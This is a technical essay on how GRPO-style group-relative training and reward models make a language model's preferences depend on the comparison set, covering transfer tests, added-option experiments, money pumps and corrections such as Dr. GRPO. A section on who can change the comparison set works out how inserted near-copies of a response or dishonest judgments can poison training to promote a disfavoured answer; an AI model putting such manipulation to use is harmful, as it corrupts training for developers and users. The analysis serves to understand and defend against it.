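We can also apply GRPO's formula to Bavard and colleagues' symbols. Suppose each pair of symbols is a separate prompt, each group contains one response for each symbol, and the payoffs are independent. The table shows the average advantages.

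| Option | Average payoff | Centring only | Centring and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich pair, better | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Rich pair, worse | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Poor pair, better | 0.075 | +0.025 | +0.5 |
| Poor pair, worse | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.5 |

The better option in the poor pair gets a positive advantage and the worse option in the rich pair gets a negative one, although the rich pair's option is worth more than three times as much. GRPO has still ranked the options within each pair correctly. A problem would arise only if the model later had to choose between these two options and preferred the one with the higher past advantage. It would then make the same mistake as the human participants.

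Training on the raw payoffs would change the policy in the same direction, because the baseline cancels out of the average update here. Group comparison therefore isn't the cause of this pattern. Any method that only adjusts probabilities within a prompt learns which option is better for that prompt, not how much it is worth.

Scaling changes how the two winners compare. With centring alone, the rich pair's winner has ten times the advantage of the poor pair's winner, so it would rank higher in a direct comparison. With scaling, both have an advantage of +0.5 and would tie. A transfer test for scaling should therefore compare winners with winners, because a reversal between the poor pair's winner and the rich pair's loser would not show that scaling was responsible.

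### How an advantage can carry over between prompts

A response to one prompt never competes directly with a response to another, so these advantages can affect a later choice only through the model's shared parameters. Suppose one training step uses responses z₁ to z_G to prompt x. To a first approximation, it changes the log-probability of a response y to a different prompt x′ by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x')\approx\frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log\pi(z_i\mid x)$$

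where η is the learning rate. The dot product is positive if the same changes to the parameters make both responses more likely, and close to zero if the two responses depend on unrelated parameters. As *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* shows for responses that training never sampled, nothing in this change reflects y's own reward.

Suppose a model is weak at cooking questions, where answers with a worked example score 0.3 and other answers score 0.1. It is strong on tenancy law, where answers with a checklist score 0.8 and other answers score 0.9. Training makes worked examples more common in cooking and checklists less common in tenancy law. If both habits carry over to gardening, the model will favour worked examples over checklists, even though answers with checklists scored far higher.

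That may be the right lesson. Worked examples improved the answers and checklists made them worse, so a model facing a new topic could reasonably prefer worked examples. The human experiments count a choice as a mistake because the payoffs have a common unit, and a euro is worth the same in every pair. Judges' scores often lack a common unit, so a score of 0.8 on an easy prompt may be weaker evidence about a habit than a score of 0.3 on a hard one.

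It is also unclear how far a policy carries preferences over to new pairs. Klein and colleagues argue that policy learning, which adjusts choice probabilities without estimating values, can't explain their results, because a learner with a separate rule for each pair would have no preference when two options were first paired. That is true if the rules share nothing. But if each option has a single strength that counts in every pair, the option that beat its original partner by more will usually end up stronger, and the learner will prefer it. Bavard and colleagues, by contrast, describe their relative model as conceptually similar to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. A language model lies somewhere between separate rules and single strengths, so only an experiment can determine how much it carries over.

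### Transfer tests on language models

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, gave transfer tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral. The tests were *bandit tasks*, in which the chooser learns from experience which slot machines pay best. In each round, the model chose between two or sometimes three machines, using a prompt that listed the payoffs from all earlier rounds. After 48 to 60 rounds, it chose between machines from different groups, without feedback. The researchers ran five tasks, 30 times each for every model and version of the prompt.

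The standard prompt only listed the payoffs, while the other version also stated how each machine's payoff in a round compared with the others.

| Average over tasks and models | Payoffs only | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice during learning | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Best choice in the transfer test | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Chose the machine that had usually beaten its partner | 69.8% | 82.9% |

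The comparisons made the models better at choosing within the original groups and worse at choosing between groups, the same trade-off that Bavard and colleagues found in people. The bias was strongest in a task with four pairs of machines, whose average payoffs ran from 15 and 18 dollars in the lowest pair to 33 and 36 in the highest. Always picking the machine with the higher average payoff would have meant choosing one that had been the better of its pair 62.5% of the time. The models did so 72.1% of the time with the standard prompt and 92.6% with comparisons. The bias was less consistent in the other tasks, and with the standard prompt Hayes and colleagues found it significant in only two of the five tasks.

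These results provide little evidence about GRPO, because the models learned about the machines only from the prompt and their parameters never changed during the tasks. Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma-7B, which had been trained only to predict text. On the same four-pair task, it chose former winners 61% of the time with the standard prompt and 91% with comparisons. So a model can show this bias before any reinforcement learning.

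*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared learning from a prompt with learning through parameter updates on the same streams of tasks. It used Qwen3.5-9B, with GRPO for the updates. The paper shows that such a matched comparison is practical, although it measured success on coding, database and similar tasks rather than preferences between options from different groups.

The 2024 results may also not apply to current models. Hayes and colleagues note that in their earlier study, *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, asking the models to estimate expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the bias. Reasoning models may make such estimates without being asked. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared reasoning models with conversational ones on risky choices. The reasoning models behaved similarly whether the prompt stated the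 odds or listed past outcomes, while the conversational models behaved very differently between the two formats. The paper suggests that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor. It did not test options learned in separate groups, so reasoning models could still have the relative-value bias.

No one appears to have published a transfer test on policies trained with GRPO using different groupmates. The closest evidence is Gao and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with Team-GRPO, but the reward there depended on the group by design.

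### Adding an option to the menu

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* reports the most careful added-option test so far. The test used Jev, a commercial model that receives a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. In 299,463 calls, Jev classified banking queries, requests to a digital assistant and news stories. The researchers registered their hypotheses and fixed the materials and analysis before the first measurement.

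For each text, they compared the correct label A with the strongest wrong label B, first on their own and then with one of five added labels. They used every order of the options, so that position effects would not look like effects of the added label. The main results cover 647 texts on which Jev had given both A and B at least a 5% chance when it chose from a full list of labels. The measure was the log-odds

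$$L=\ln\frac{P(A)+0.005}{P(B)+0.005}$$

with the small constants to handle probabilities of zero. The unit is the *nat*. A shift of 0.2 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.2, and a shift of 0.5 multiplies them by about 1.6.

Jev often gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so L would shift even if the added label had no effect. To correct for this, the researchers measured each set of options twice. Let Δ be the shift after adding a label, n₂ the difference between the two measurements with two options, and n₃ the same difference with three. The squared effect of the added label is then, on average,

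$$\Delta^2-\frac{n_2^2+n_3^2}{2}$$

For example, if the real shift is 0.3 and the noise in Δ has a standard deviation of 0.15, Δ² averages 0.09 + 0.0225. Subtracting the second term, which averages 0.0225, leaves 0.09. Averaging over many texts and then taking the square root gives the typical size of the shift, 0.3.

| Added label | Typical shift, banking | Typical shift, assistant requests | Average direction |
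|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random, same subject | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 |

In these results, the added label is listed last, and a positive direction means a shift towards the correct label. Every added label shifted the odds by more than the noise of 0.15 to 0.17 nats, even labels from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability. The effect on decisions was smaller. Across all the banking queries, most additions changed the top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, and adding a paraphrase changed it in 15%.

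The direction matches the similarity effect, not the attraction effect. Adding a label similar to the wrong one lowered the wrong label's probability, whereas a decoy would have raised it. But this isn't the test that Huber and colleagues gave their students, because the added labels were chosen to be similar to the wrong label, not worse than it in every respect. The result rules out attraction to merely similar options, though Jev might still respond to a true decoy.

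Adding the paraphrase recreates the red bus/blue bus problem. The correct label had an average probability of 65.6% before the researchers added the paraphrase. Under Luce's axiom, this would have fallen to about 49%. If Jev had treated the two wordings as one option, it would have stayed at 65.6%, and the wordings would have split the rest evenly. It fell to 64.0%, while the paraphrase got 12.4% and the original wording about 24%. Jev mostly treated the two wordings as one option when it compared them with the correct label, but it didn't give them equal probability.

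Longer lists shifted the odds more. With four options, the typical shift from the two-option odds was 0.26 nats. With 255 options, it was 0.80 nats when the researchers filled out the list mainly with labels from the same subject and 1.02 nats when they used unrelated labels. At that length, unrelated labels also shifted the odds against the correct answer. A shift of 1 nat moves a probability of 70% to 46% or 86%, depending on direction.

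*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) repeated the test on Laya, a small open model that also reads all the options together. The study kept the correct answer and one rival fixed while adding other options. Each doubling of the list moved the log-odds towards the correct answer by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released model and 0.80 to 2.07 in a fine-tuned version. These figures come from the raw scores, which the program divides by a temperature to produce probabilities. The fine-tuned version's temperature is 5, so its reported log-odds shift by only 0.16 to 0.41. The raw figures therefore don't show that fine-tuning made Laya's probabilities more dependent on the list of options. The study also didn't control how similar the added options were, so its results don't show which mechanism caused the shifts.

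In the Jev study's added-option tests, a comparison model that scored each option separately shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Another comparison model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, is an ordinary language model without chat tuning, and it shifted by 0.70 to 1.10 nats when it read the options in a prompt. A language model can therefore depend heavily on the set of options simply because the set is part of its input. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option reduced its shift to below 0.02 nats, but Jev then picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often.

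### Matched training runs

To test how the comparison set affects a trained model, a developer needs training runs that differ only in the responses used for comparison. In ordinary GRPO, those responses come from the policy, so changing them would also change which responses training reinforces. The developer can avoid this by adding stored responses to each group. Their rewards count towards the group's mean and standard deviation, but the policy isn't trained on them.

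Suppose a developer trains a policy to give worked examples on cooking questions and checklists on tenancy questions. A fixed rule gives answers 0.6 if they have the habit for their topic and 0.4 if they don't, so the judge can't cause any difference in the results. Each group contains four responses from the policy, two with the habit and two without, and four stored responses from one of two sets.

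| Stored scores | Group mean | Group standard deviation | Advantages of the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.079 | ±1.26 |
| Wide: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.361 | ±0.28 |

The policy's responses and their scores are the same in both rows, but the narrow set makes the advantages 4.6 times as large. With centring alone, the advantages would be ±0.1 in both rows.

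One run uses the narrow set for cooking and the wide set for tenancy law, and a second run swaps them. The developer then repeats both runs with centring but no scaling, which makes four runs in all. The advantages in those two runs need to be multiplied by about 7.7. Otherwise, the runs would show smaller differences just because the policy had changed less.

The stored responses should have the same average score as the policy's own responses. If they scored much lower, nearly all the policy's advantages would be positive. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* shows that when the sampled responses' advantages sum to more than zero, the update also lowers the probability of responses that weren't sampled. In its experiments, multiplying the advantages of correct answers by ten made the model's output much less varied. Dividing them by ten kept the output more varied but risked unstable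 training. Matching the averages prevents this effect from creating a difference between the runs, but the developer has to update the stored sets as the policy improves.

For the transfer test, the developer asks each trained model new gardening questions, with no stored responses, and counts how many answers contain a worked example and how many contain a checklist. The numbers below are hypothetical log-odds, where positive values mean that worked examples are more likely than checklists.

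| Training | Narrow set in cooking | Narrow set in tenancy law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring and scaling | +0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Centring only | +0.25 | +0.15 | 0.1 |

If swapping the stored sets changes the preference when scaling is on but barely changes it when scaling is off, that would count as an effect of normalization. A natural preference for worked examples can't explain this result, because it would affect both columns equally.

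Training is random too, so the developer should repeat every run with a different random seed and apply the Jev study's noise correction to whole runs. If repeated runs typically differ by 0.3, the correction reduces the difference of 1.4 only to about 1.37. For the difference of 0.1, the corrected squared effect is negative, so there is no evidence of a real effect. Testing more gardening questions doesn't replace repeating the runs, because the same random variation in training affects all of one model's answers.

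If the preference changes by a similar amount without scaling, the stored responses are affecting it in another way, such as through clipping or a drift in the averages. If it doesn't change in either case, the habits may not carry over to gardening, or training may have been too weak. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 30 prompts in which the model learned nothing, and training worked only after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They attribute the failure to most groups soon reaching identical scores, even if every response in a group was unsafe, but they did not report how many groups did so. A developer should record how many groups have identical scores, counting only the policy's own responses, since stored ones would hide the problem. An extra run that rewards worked examples and ignores checklists would show whether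 the gardening test can detect a preference that training is known to have created.

Testing several checkpoints would show whether a difference between the two habits is temporary or lasting. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the narrow set may only make a habit spread faster, and the difference could shrink once both habits are nearly universal in their own topics. With a penalty, the difference should last longer, because scaling reduces the penalty's relative weight when the scores in a group are close together.

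In the added-option test, the developer should give the original model and all the trained ones a menu of two options, then add a third and measure each model's preference again with the options in every order. If the preference shifts by 0.8 nats in the original model and in all four trained models, training has not changed the model's sensitivity to menus. If it shifts by 1.1 in both scaled runs and still by 0.8 in both centring-only runs, scaling has probably made the model more sensitive, though not because of particular groupmates. Menu sensitivity would be linked to particular groupmates only if the shift changed when the stored sets were swapped.

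Rewards based on win rates need a different pair of runs, because they can depend on the group even without division by the standard deviation. The developer can compare the policy's responses with a stored response C in one run and with a neutral stored response in the other, only centring the rewards in both. If A leads B in one run and B leads A in the other, the comparisons caused the reversal, and removing the division would not fix it. Single-letter answers, like those in Gao and colleagues' experiment, would keep the compute for this test low.

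## Deciding whether the dependence is incoherent or open to manipulation

Finding that the comparison set affects a model doesn't settle whether anything is wrong. Preferences are *arbitrary* if training with other samples in the comparison set would have produced different preferences. They are *incoherent* if the finished model's choices conflict with each other, and *manipulable* if someone who controls the alternatives can steer them.

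Arbitrariness, incoherence and openness to manipulation each require different evidence. A developer can detect arbitrariness only by comparing training runs, but can find incoherence in a single model's choices. Manipulation requires access to the comparison set and a predictable effect. If changing the other samples in the group shifts a preference in unpredictable directions, the preference is arbitrary, but nobody can exploit it.

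### Consistent rankings that arose by chance

The two developers in the earlier example used the same judges but got reward models that ranked A and B in opposite orders, because response C was more common in one dataset. Each reward model still gives every response a single score, so its ranking has no cycles, and adding a response to the set being ranked never changes the order of two others. A policy trained on either model could satisfy Luce's axiom exactly.

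People's tastes often depend on similar accidents. Someone may prefer jazz to folk because of the records their parents happened to own and still choose between albums with perfect consistency. Such an accident does little harm when it decides between two equally good openings for a cover letter, A and B. But if 60% of judges prefer A, a developer who wants to follow the majority has good reason to object when B ranks first because of the number of Cs in a dataset.

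A model's preferences can also be incoherent without being arbitrary. The model may have learned a decoy effect from human writing, so that its choices conflict in the same way after every training run, whatever the groupmates were.

### Making a chooser pay for switching

The usual argument against inconsistent choices is the *money pump*, a series of trades that the chooser accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off. Suppose a model that buys laptops for a company chooses A from {A, B} but B from {A, B, C}. It already owns B, and a dealer offers to exchange it for A if the model pays 5 dollars. The model accepts. The dealer then adds C to the offer, so the model now prefers B and pays another 5 dollars to swap back. It owns the laptop it started with and has lost 10 dollars. The dealer can withdraw C and begin again.

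This assumes that the model's preferences are strong enough to justify the fees. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book defending such reasoning, holds that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another should accept some loss, perhaps a tiny one, to get it.

A model given the dealer's plan can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. It can predict that it will choose B once C appears. Paying for A now would then leave it with B but 10 dollars poorer than if it refused, so it refuses. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts this reply to the standard pump. It also requires that the chooser know the whole sequence in advance, because losing to someone with more information need not indicate irrationality.

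Foresight doesn't protect every chooser from losing money. Suppose someone owns A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A dealer offers to stop trading for a small fee, leaving them with A. If they refuse, the dealer will offer to swap A for B, and if they refuse that too, to swap A for C. They would accept the last swap because they prefer C to A. Knowing this, they would accept B at the second step because they prefer it to C. So they expect to end up with B unless they pay the fee, and they pay because they prefer A minus the fee to B. They could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) also presents a money pump against cyclic preferences.

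The laptop buyer's preferences need not form a cycle, since it may prefer A to B, B to C and A to C when it sees only two laptops at a time. A dealer could still offer it A today for 5 dollars, or a free pick from all three tomorrow. The model predicts that it would pick B tomorrow. If it compares only A today with B tomorrow, it pays for a laptop that it could have had free. If it treats tomorrow's laptops as part of today's menu, the presence of C makes it prefer B, so it waits and loses nothing. Whether the dealer can exploit it therefore depends on what it counts as the menu when it looks ahead. More generally, *On money pumps* (2001) shows that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

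Foresight helps a language model less if each purchase is a separate call with no record of the others, because the model then treats every offer as the only one, which is how the standard money pump works. The pump doesn't apply to a model that only writes cover letters, because that model makes no trades.

*Rational choice*, a philosophy paper, proposes a test that doesn't need a dealer. A chooser is irrational if a sequence of its own choices can lead to an outcome it would have rejected when choosing directly from all the outcomes. For example, a party guest wants exactly one glass of wine but always takes the larger of any two amounts. The host offers one glass and, if the guest accepts, a second. The guest ends up with none or two, and would do better to let the host set a limit of one beforehand.

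The laptop buyer fails this test. Choosing directly from all three laptops, it would take only B. Suppose it instead chooses first between C and "A or B", and then, if it picks the pair, between A and B. With C gone it takes A, so it never ends up with B. A buyer who would accept either A or B from the three, but only A from the two, can pass. The definition therefore allows some set dependence, but not a complete switch. Developers can run this test by asking a model to choose from three options directly and then in two steps, with the same information each time.

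### When the menu changes what an option means

Luce himself, in an example published with Howard Raiffa in 1957, described a customer who sensibly changes an order when more options are added. The customer orders fish from a menu of steak and fish, then switches to steak when the waiter adds that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. The customer likes steak only when a good kitchen cooks it, and knows from experience that only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

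*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) pairs this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Both people violate Chernoff's condition, a weak consistency requirement that someone who picks x and rejects y from a menu can't pick y when more options are added.

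The diner and the guest have different reasons. The diner learns about the steak from the extra dishes, and we can describe the steak's quality without mentioning the menu. The guest learns nothing new about apples but cares whether an apple is the last one, which depends on what else is on the tray.

Both kinds of dependence have counterparts in group-relative training, and neither is a fault in itself. A judge that reads a whole group may use one response to detect a wrong date in another, and justifiably lower the score of the response with the error. A diversity bonus resembles the rule about the last apple, because whether a response is a near-copy depends on the other responses in the group.

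*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) concludes from such cases that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show how to restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when there are others" as two different options. But they agree with Sen that this doesn't remove the problem, because we need to know the guest's reasons to decide which options to separate.

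Without some limit, redescribing the options could excuse any inconsistency. The laptop buyer could call B "B when C is available" and claim never to have switched. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. On the other hand, some defenders of the consistency conditions reply that the conditions apply only when a new option carries no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* warns that this reply can become a way of protecting the conditions from any criticism.

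Developers can test a proposed justification for a language model's dependence on the options it is shown. Suppose a model changes its choice between two flats when a third, more expensive flat joins the list. The model may have inferred from the new flat that rents in the area are high. The developer can add the average local rent to both prompts and repeat the comparison. If the third flat still shifts the odds by as much, information about rents doesn't explain the change. Developers can also test whether the model is following a claimed rule. If it avoids the last apple out of politeness, it should avoid the last pear too.

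### When obeying Luce's axiom is the fault

Violating Luce's axiom can be reasonable. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a language version of the red bus/blue bus problem. If half of people choose "dog" as their favourite pet and half choose "cat", adding "feline" as an option should not change the share who choose "dog", but Luce's axiom would wrongly cut it from a half to a third. The problem is hard to avoid in language because nearly every answer has paraphrases.

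Many reward models build in the axiom by giving each response a fixed score and assuming that people choose from a set according to the softmax rule. Suppose 60% of people want a detailed answer, 40% want a concise one, and nobody minds which answer of the preferred kind they get. If every set contains two detailed answers and one concise one, each detailed answer gets 30% of the choices and the concise one gets 40%. The best-fitting reward model then scores the concise answer higher by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. If every set contains one answer of each kind, the best-fitting model scores the detailed answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, even though people's preferences are the same.

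Xu and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose each set contains n responses sampled from a policy that produces the majority's preferred kind with probability ζ. With enough data, training favours the minority's kind whenever the majority's share of the population is below

$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^n}{1-\zeta^n-(1-\zeta)^n}$$

The threshold is the average share of the majority's kind in sets that contain both kinds. For pairs it is always one half, so the majority wins. For sets of four and a ζ of 0.8 it is about 66%, so a majority of 60% loses. The threshold rises with ζ, so the majority is more likely to lose when the policy already gives most people what they want.

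They also tested this with a real reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges, with instructions that led it to choose an informative answer about 70% of the time. When each training set had one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each set had one concise answer and three informative ones, the model's accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the concise answers higher.

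The test is narrow, since it uses one question and simulated judges, but arithmetic predicts its result. If three informative answers split 70% of the choices evenly, each gets about 23%, less than the 30% that go to the concise one.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise results might be more robust, though they warn that it could have other flaws. This conversion wouldn't fix the problem in the example with two detailed answers. If the program records that the chosen answer beat each of the others, the concise answer beats a given detailed one in 40% of sets and loses to it in 30%. In the remaining 30%, people choose the other detailed answer, so the program records nothing about this pair. Asking people to compare each pair directly would recover the true result of 60 to 40.

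Some methods go wrong even with pairs. *Inclusive learning* trains a policy to reflect the range of people's preferences, using the probability of each wording as its score. Suppose the majority's answer has 10 equally good wordings, the minority's has N, and the majority is again 60%. Ignoring the penalty for leaving the original model, the policy gives the majority's answer with probability

$$\frac{15}{15+N}$$

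This is 60% when N is 10, as intended, but only 13% when N is 100. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because long answers can be worded in more ways.

The reward models in these examples are coherent, since each response has one score regardless of the alternatives, but they are wrong about what most people want. A better check is to merge paraphrases before comparing the odds between distinct answers. Regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises an old option's share, is also a more informative test here than Luce's axiom. If every person has a fixed ranking, a new option can displace an old one from first place but never promote one to it, so no old option's share can rise. Duplicates can therefore explain a change in the odds, but an increase in an old option's share means that somebody's choice depended on the set, as the diner's did.

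### Mistakes about which alternatives were available

Being wrong about the comparison set can do even more damage than being wrong about how people choose from it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

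The inferred preference can be the opposite of the true one. Suppose a person who dislikes lava chooses a route across 5 squares of it over a route across 6. A robot assumes the person chooses by softmax and considers two possibilities, that each square is worth −1 or +1 to the person.

| Routes the robot assumes were available | Odds, given the choice of 5 |
|---|---|
| 5 and 6 squares (correct) | 2.7 to 1 that the person dislikes lava |
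| 1, 2 and 5 squares | 71 to 1 that the person likes lava |
| 1, 2, 5 and 6 squares | 20 to 1 that the person likes lava |

The second row is the worst because the person's choice looks like the worst one available. Adding the 6-square route to the robot's list weakens the wrong conclusion but doesn't correct it.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four small grid worlds. They measured *regret*, the reward the robot lost by acting on its mistaken inference instead of the one it would have drawn from the correct set. When the robot wrongly assumed the person could demonstrate the best route, the average regret was 0.23 if the robot's list included all the person's real options and 2.06 if it left some out. The median was zero in both cases, and one run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of the higher average. These results are good evidence that inversions can be disastrous,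 but they provide little evidence of how common inversions are.

If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the reverse, the mistakes cancel out and the expected regret is zero. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set when in doubt, because that makes the worst kind of error less likely.

This problem doesn't arise in GRPO's own calculation, because the program has an exact list of the responses in the group. It can arise when developers collect feedback from people. If a chatbot writes four drafts and a user reads only two before keeping one, developers who log all four will count the choice as a win over two drafts the user never read. Developers should therefore record which drafts the user saw.

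### Who can change the comparison set

Someone can promote a response without changing its quality by changing the responses it is compared with. People who write the prompts, insert responses or supply the judgments can do this. The policy also has some influence over the comparison set, because it generates the other responses in the group.

People who write prompts have the least direct control over the comparison set, because the policy generates the responses. A user whose conversations become training data could phrase requests so that the policy often produces a decoy. But a decoy that keeps losing becomes rarer as training continues, so the user would have to keep finding prompts that bring it back.

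Inserting responses is more powerful because training can't make stored responses less frequent. The inserted responses need only be near-copies of an existing one. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, and someone who favours B adds copies of it with a small flaw, such as a clumsy last sentence. Judges who prefer A to B also prefer A to the copies, and the other 40% prefer the copies to A. The table shows the win rates in a group with one A and one B.

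| Copies of B added | Win rate of A | Win rate of B, if judges always notice the flaw | Win rate of B, if judges never notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 45% |
| 3 | 60% | 85% | 47.5% |

A single copy reverses the order if judges reliably see that it is worse. Copies that judges can't tell from B narrow the gap but never close it. If judges prefer B to a copy with probability w, B overtakes A when the number of copies exceeds

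$$\frac{0.2}{w-0.6}$$

This takes two copies when w is 0.8, and no number of copies is enough when w is 0.6 or less. Deleting exact duplicates is a weak defence, because the copies that help B most are recognizably different from it.

The attack can fail if the program also trains on the inserted copies. With three flawed copies, centring gives A an advantage of +0.10, B +0.35 and each copy −0.15. The copies' total of −0.45 outweighs B's +0.35, so the update still favours A if the policy can't make B more likely without also making the copies more likely. The attack works best when the inserted responses count towards the comparison but not towards the update, which is often the case for stored examples.

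Even a minority of the people who supply judgments can achieve a similar result by lying about a response that hardly matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out this incentive in the Borda count. Suppose all judges think C is the worst response, 60% prefer A to B, and 40% prefer B to A. If everyone reports honestly, A stays ahead however common C is. If the 40% falsely rank C above A, the judgments become identical to those in the decoy example, and B overtakes A once C makes up more than 20% of groupmates. If only a quarter of that 40% lie, C has to exceed 50%. None of them has to misstate their preference between A and B, so checking that comparison alone won't expose them.

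After training, whoever writes the list of options can try to influence the model's choice. For example, a seller can list an inferior product beside the one they want a shopping model to buy. This works only if the added option affects the trained model's choice. Someone who tampers with training, however, can produce a model whose choices are perfectly consistent.

Reasonable dependence can also be abused. A bad restaurant could get Luce and Raiffa's diner to order steak by printing frog's legs on its menu. The diner would be reasoning soundly from false information. The remedy here is to verify that the option is genuine, because ignoring the rest of the menu would also discard useful information.

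### Matching the dependence to a verdict

The table gives the usual verdict for each kind of dependence. "Manipulable by" names the people who could exploit it if they had access.

| Kind of set dependence | Arbitrary? | Incoherent? | Manipulable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization changes the strength of training but keeps the order of fixed scores | In strength, and possibly in what carries over to other prompts | No | People who choose prompts or insert responses |
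| A losing third response temporarily reverses the win rates of two others | Yes, if training stops too early | No | People who keep inserting that response |
| A reward model's order depends on which responses people compared | Yes | No | People who supply responses or judgments |
| A diversity bonus falls when a response has near-copies | No, if the developer intends it | No | People who can insert copies of a rival |
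| A judge learns something relevant from the other responses | No | No | People who can insert misleading responses |
| A judge's scores shift with the group for no relevant reason | Yes, if the shift affects the trained policy | The judge is, but the policy may not be | People who can insert responses |
| A new menu option gives the finished model relevant information | No | No | People who can list false options |
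| A paraphrase takes its share mainly from the answer it repeats | No | No | People who can add paraphrases, if the highest single share wins |
| An uninformative decoy raises another option's share | Only if other groupmates would have changed the effect | Yes | People who write the menu |
| Choosing in steps leads to an outcome the model would reject in a direct choice | Only if other groupmates would have changed the result | Yes | People who control the order of the offers |

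## Choosing a correction

A developer who finds that the comparison set affects a model can change how training computes advantages, but no single change removes every fault. The table covers noise that scaling magnifies, order reversals, odds that depend on the available responses, and preferences that carry over between prompts.

| Correction | Magnified noise | Order reversal | Odds that depend on the set | Carry-over between prompts |
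|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring without scaling | Removes it | Removes it for noisy scores, not for win rates | Removes it for fixed scores, with the direct KL penalty | Removes only the part that scaling causes |
| Larger groups | Leaves it | Usually removes it for noisy scores, not for win rates | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Batch-wide scaling | Removes most of it, unless the whole batch is tightly clustered | Almost the same as centring | Almost the same as centring | Almost the same as centring |
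| A floor on the standard deviation | Limits it | Removes it for noisy scores if the floor is high enough | Leaves some of it | Limits the part that scaling causes |
| Win rates against fixed responses | Leaves it if scaling stays | Stops groupmates from reversing win rates | Removes it, with centring alone and the direct KL penalty | Leaves it |
| An absolute threshold in place of the group mean, without scaling | Removes it | Same as centring | Same as centring | Same as centring |

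### Dropping the division

The simplest correction is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and called it Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They objected that the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They note that reinforcement learning programs often divide by a standard deviation, but usually one computed over a whole batch.

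Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's loss by its length. Under the original formula, a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of one with 1,000 tokens, which encourages long wrong answers. This change is unrelated to the comparison set, but a test of Dr. GRPO against GRPO measures the combined effect of both changes.

Dropping the division keeps the erratic response Y ahead of the steady response X in the earlier example, but it can't undo the decoy reversal, because that is already in the win rates. Dropping the division also makes the odds between two responses with fixed scores independent of a third response, but only if the developer also corrects the KL penalty, as Vojnovic and Yun describe.

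The main drawback of omitting the division is smaller updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that advantages shrink nearly threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Those figures apply when only one response passes. In an evenly split group, advantages shrink by half. A higher learning rate can make up for the average reduction, but it can't restore the extra weight that the division gave to prompts with rare passes.

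### Four noisy scores

Suppose a judge gives four equally good answers scores of 0.73, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.67, so all the differences are judging errors. Four answers to another prompt in the batch differ in quality, and score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Both groups have a mean of 0.7, and GRPO gives both the same four advantages, even though the second has ten times the spread.

The table compares three corrections. The standard deviation of all eight scores is 0.159, and the floor is 0.1.

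| Method | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | Advantage of the 1.0 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | +1.34 |
| Centring only | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.30 |
| Centring and batch-wide scaling | +0.19 | +0.06 | −0.06 | −0.19 | +1.89 |
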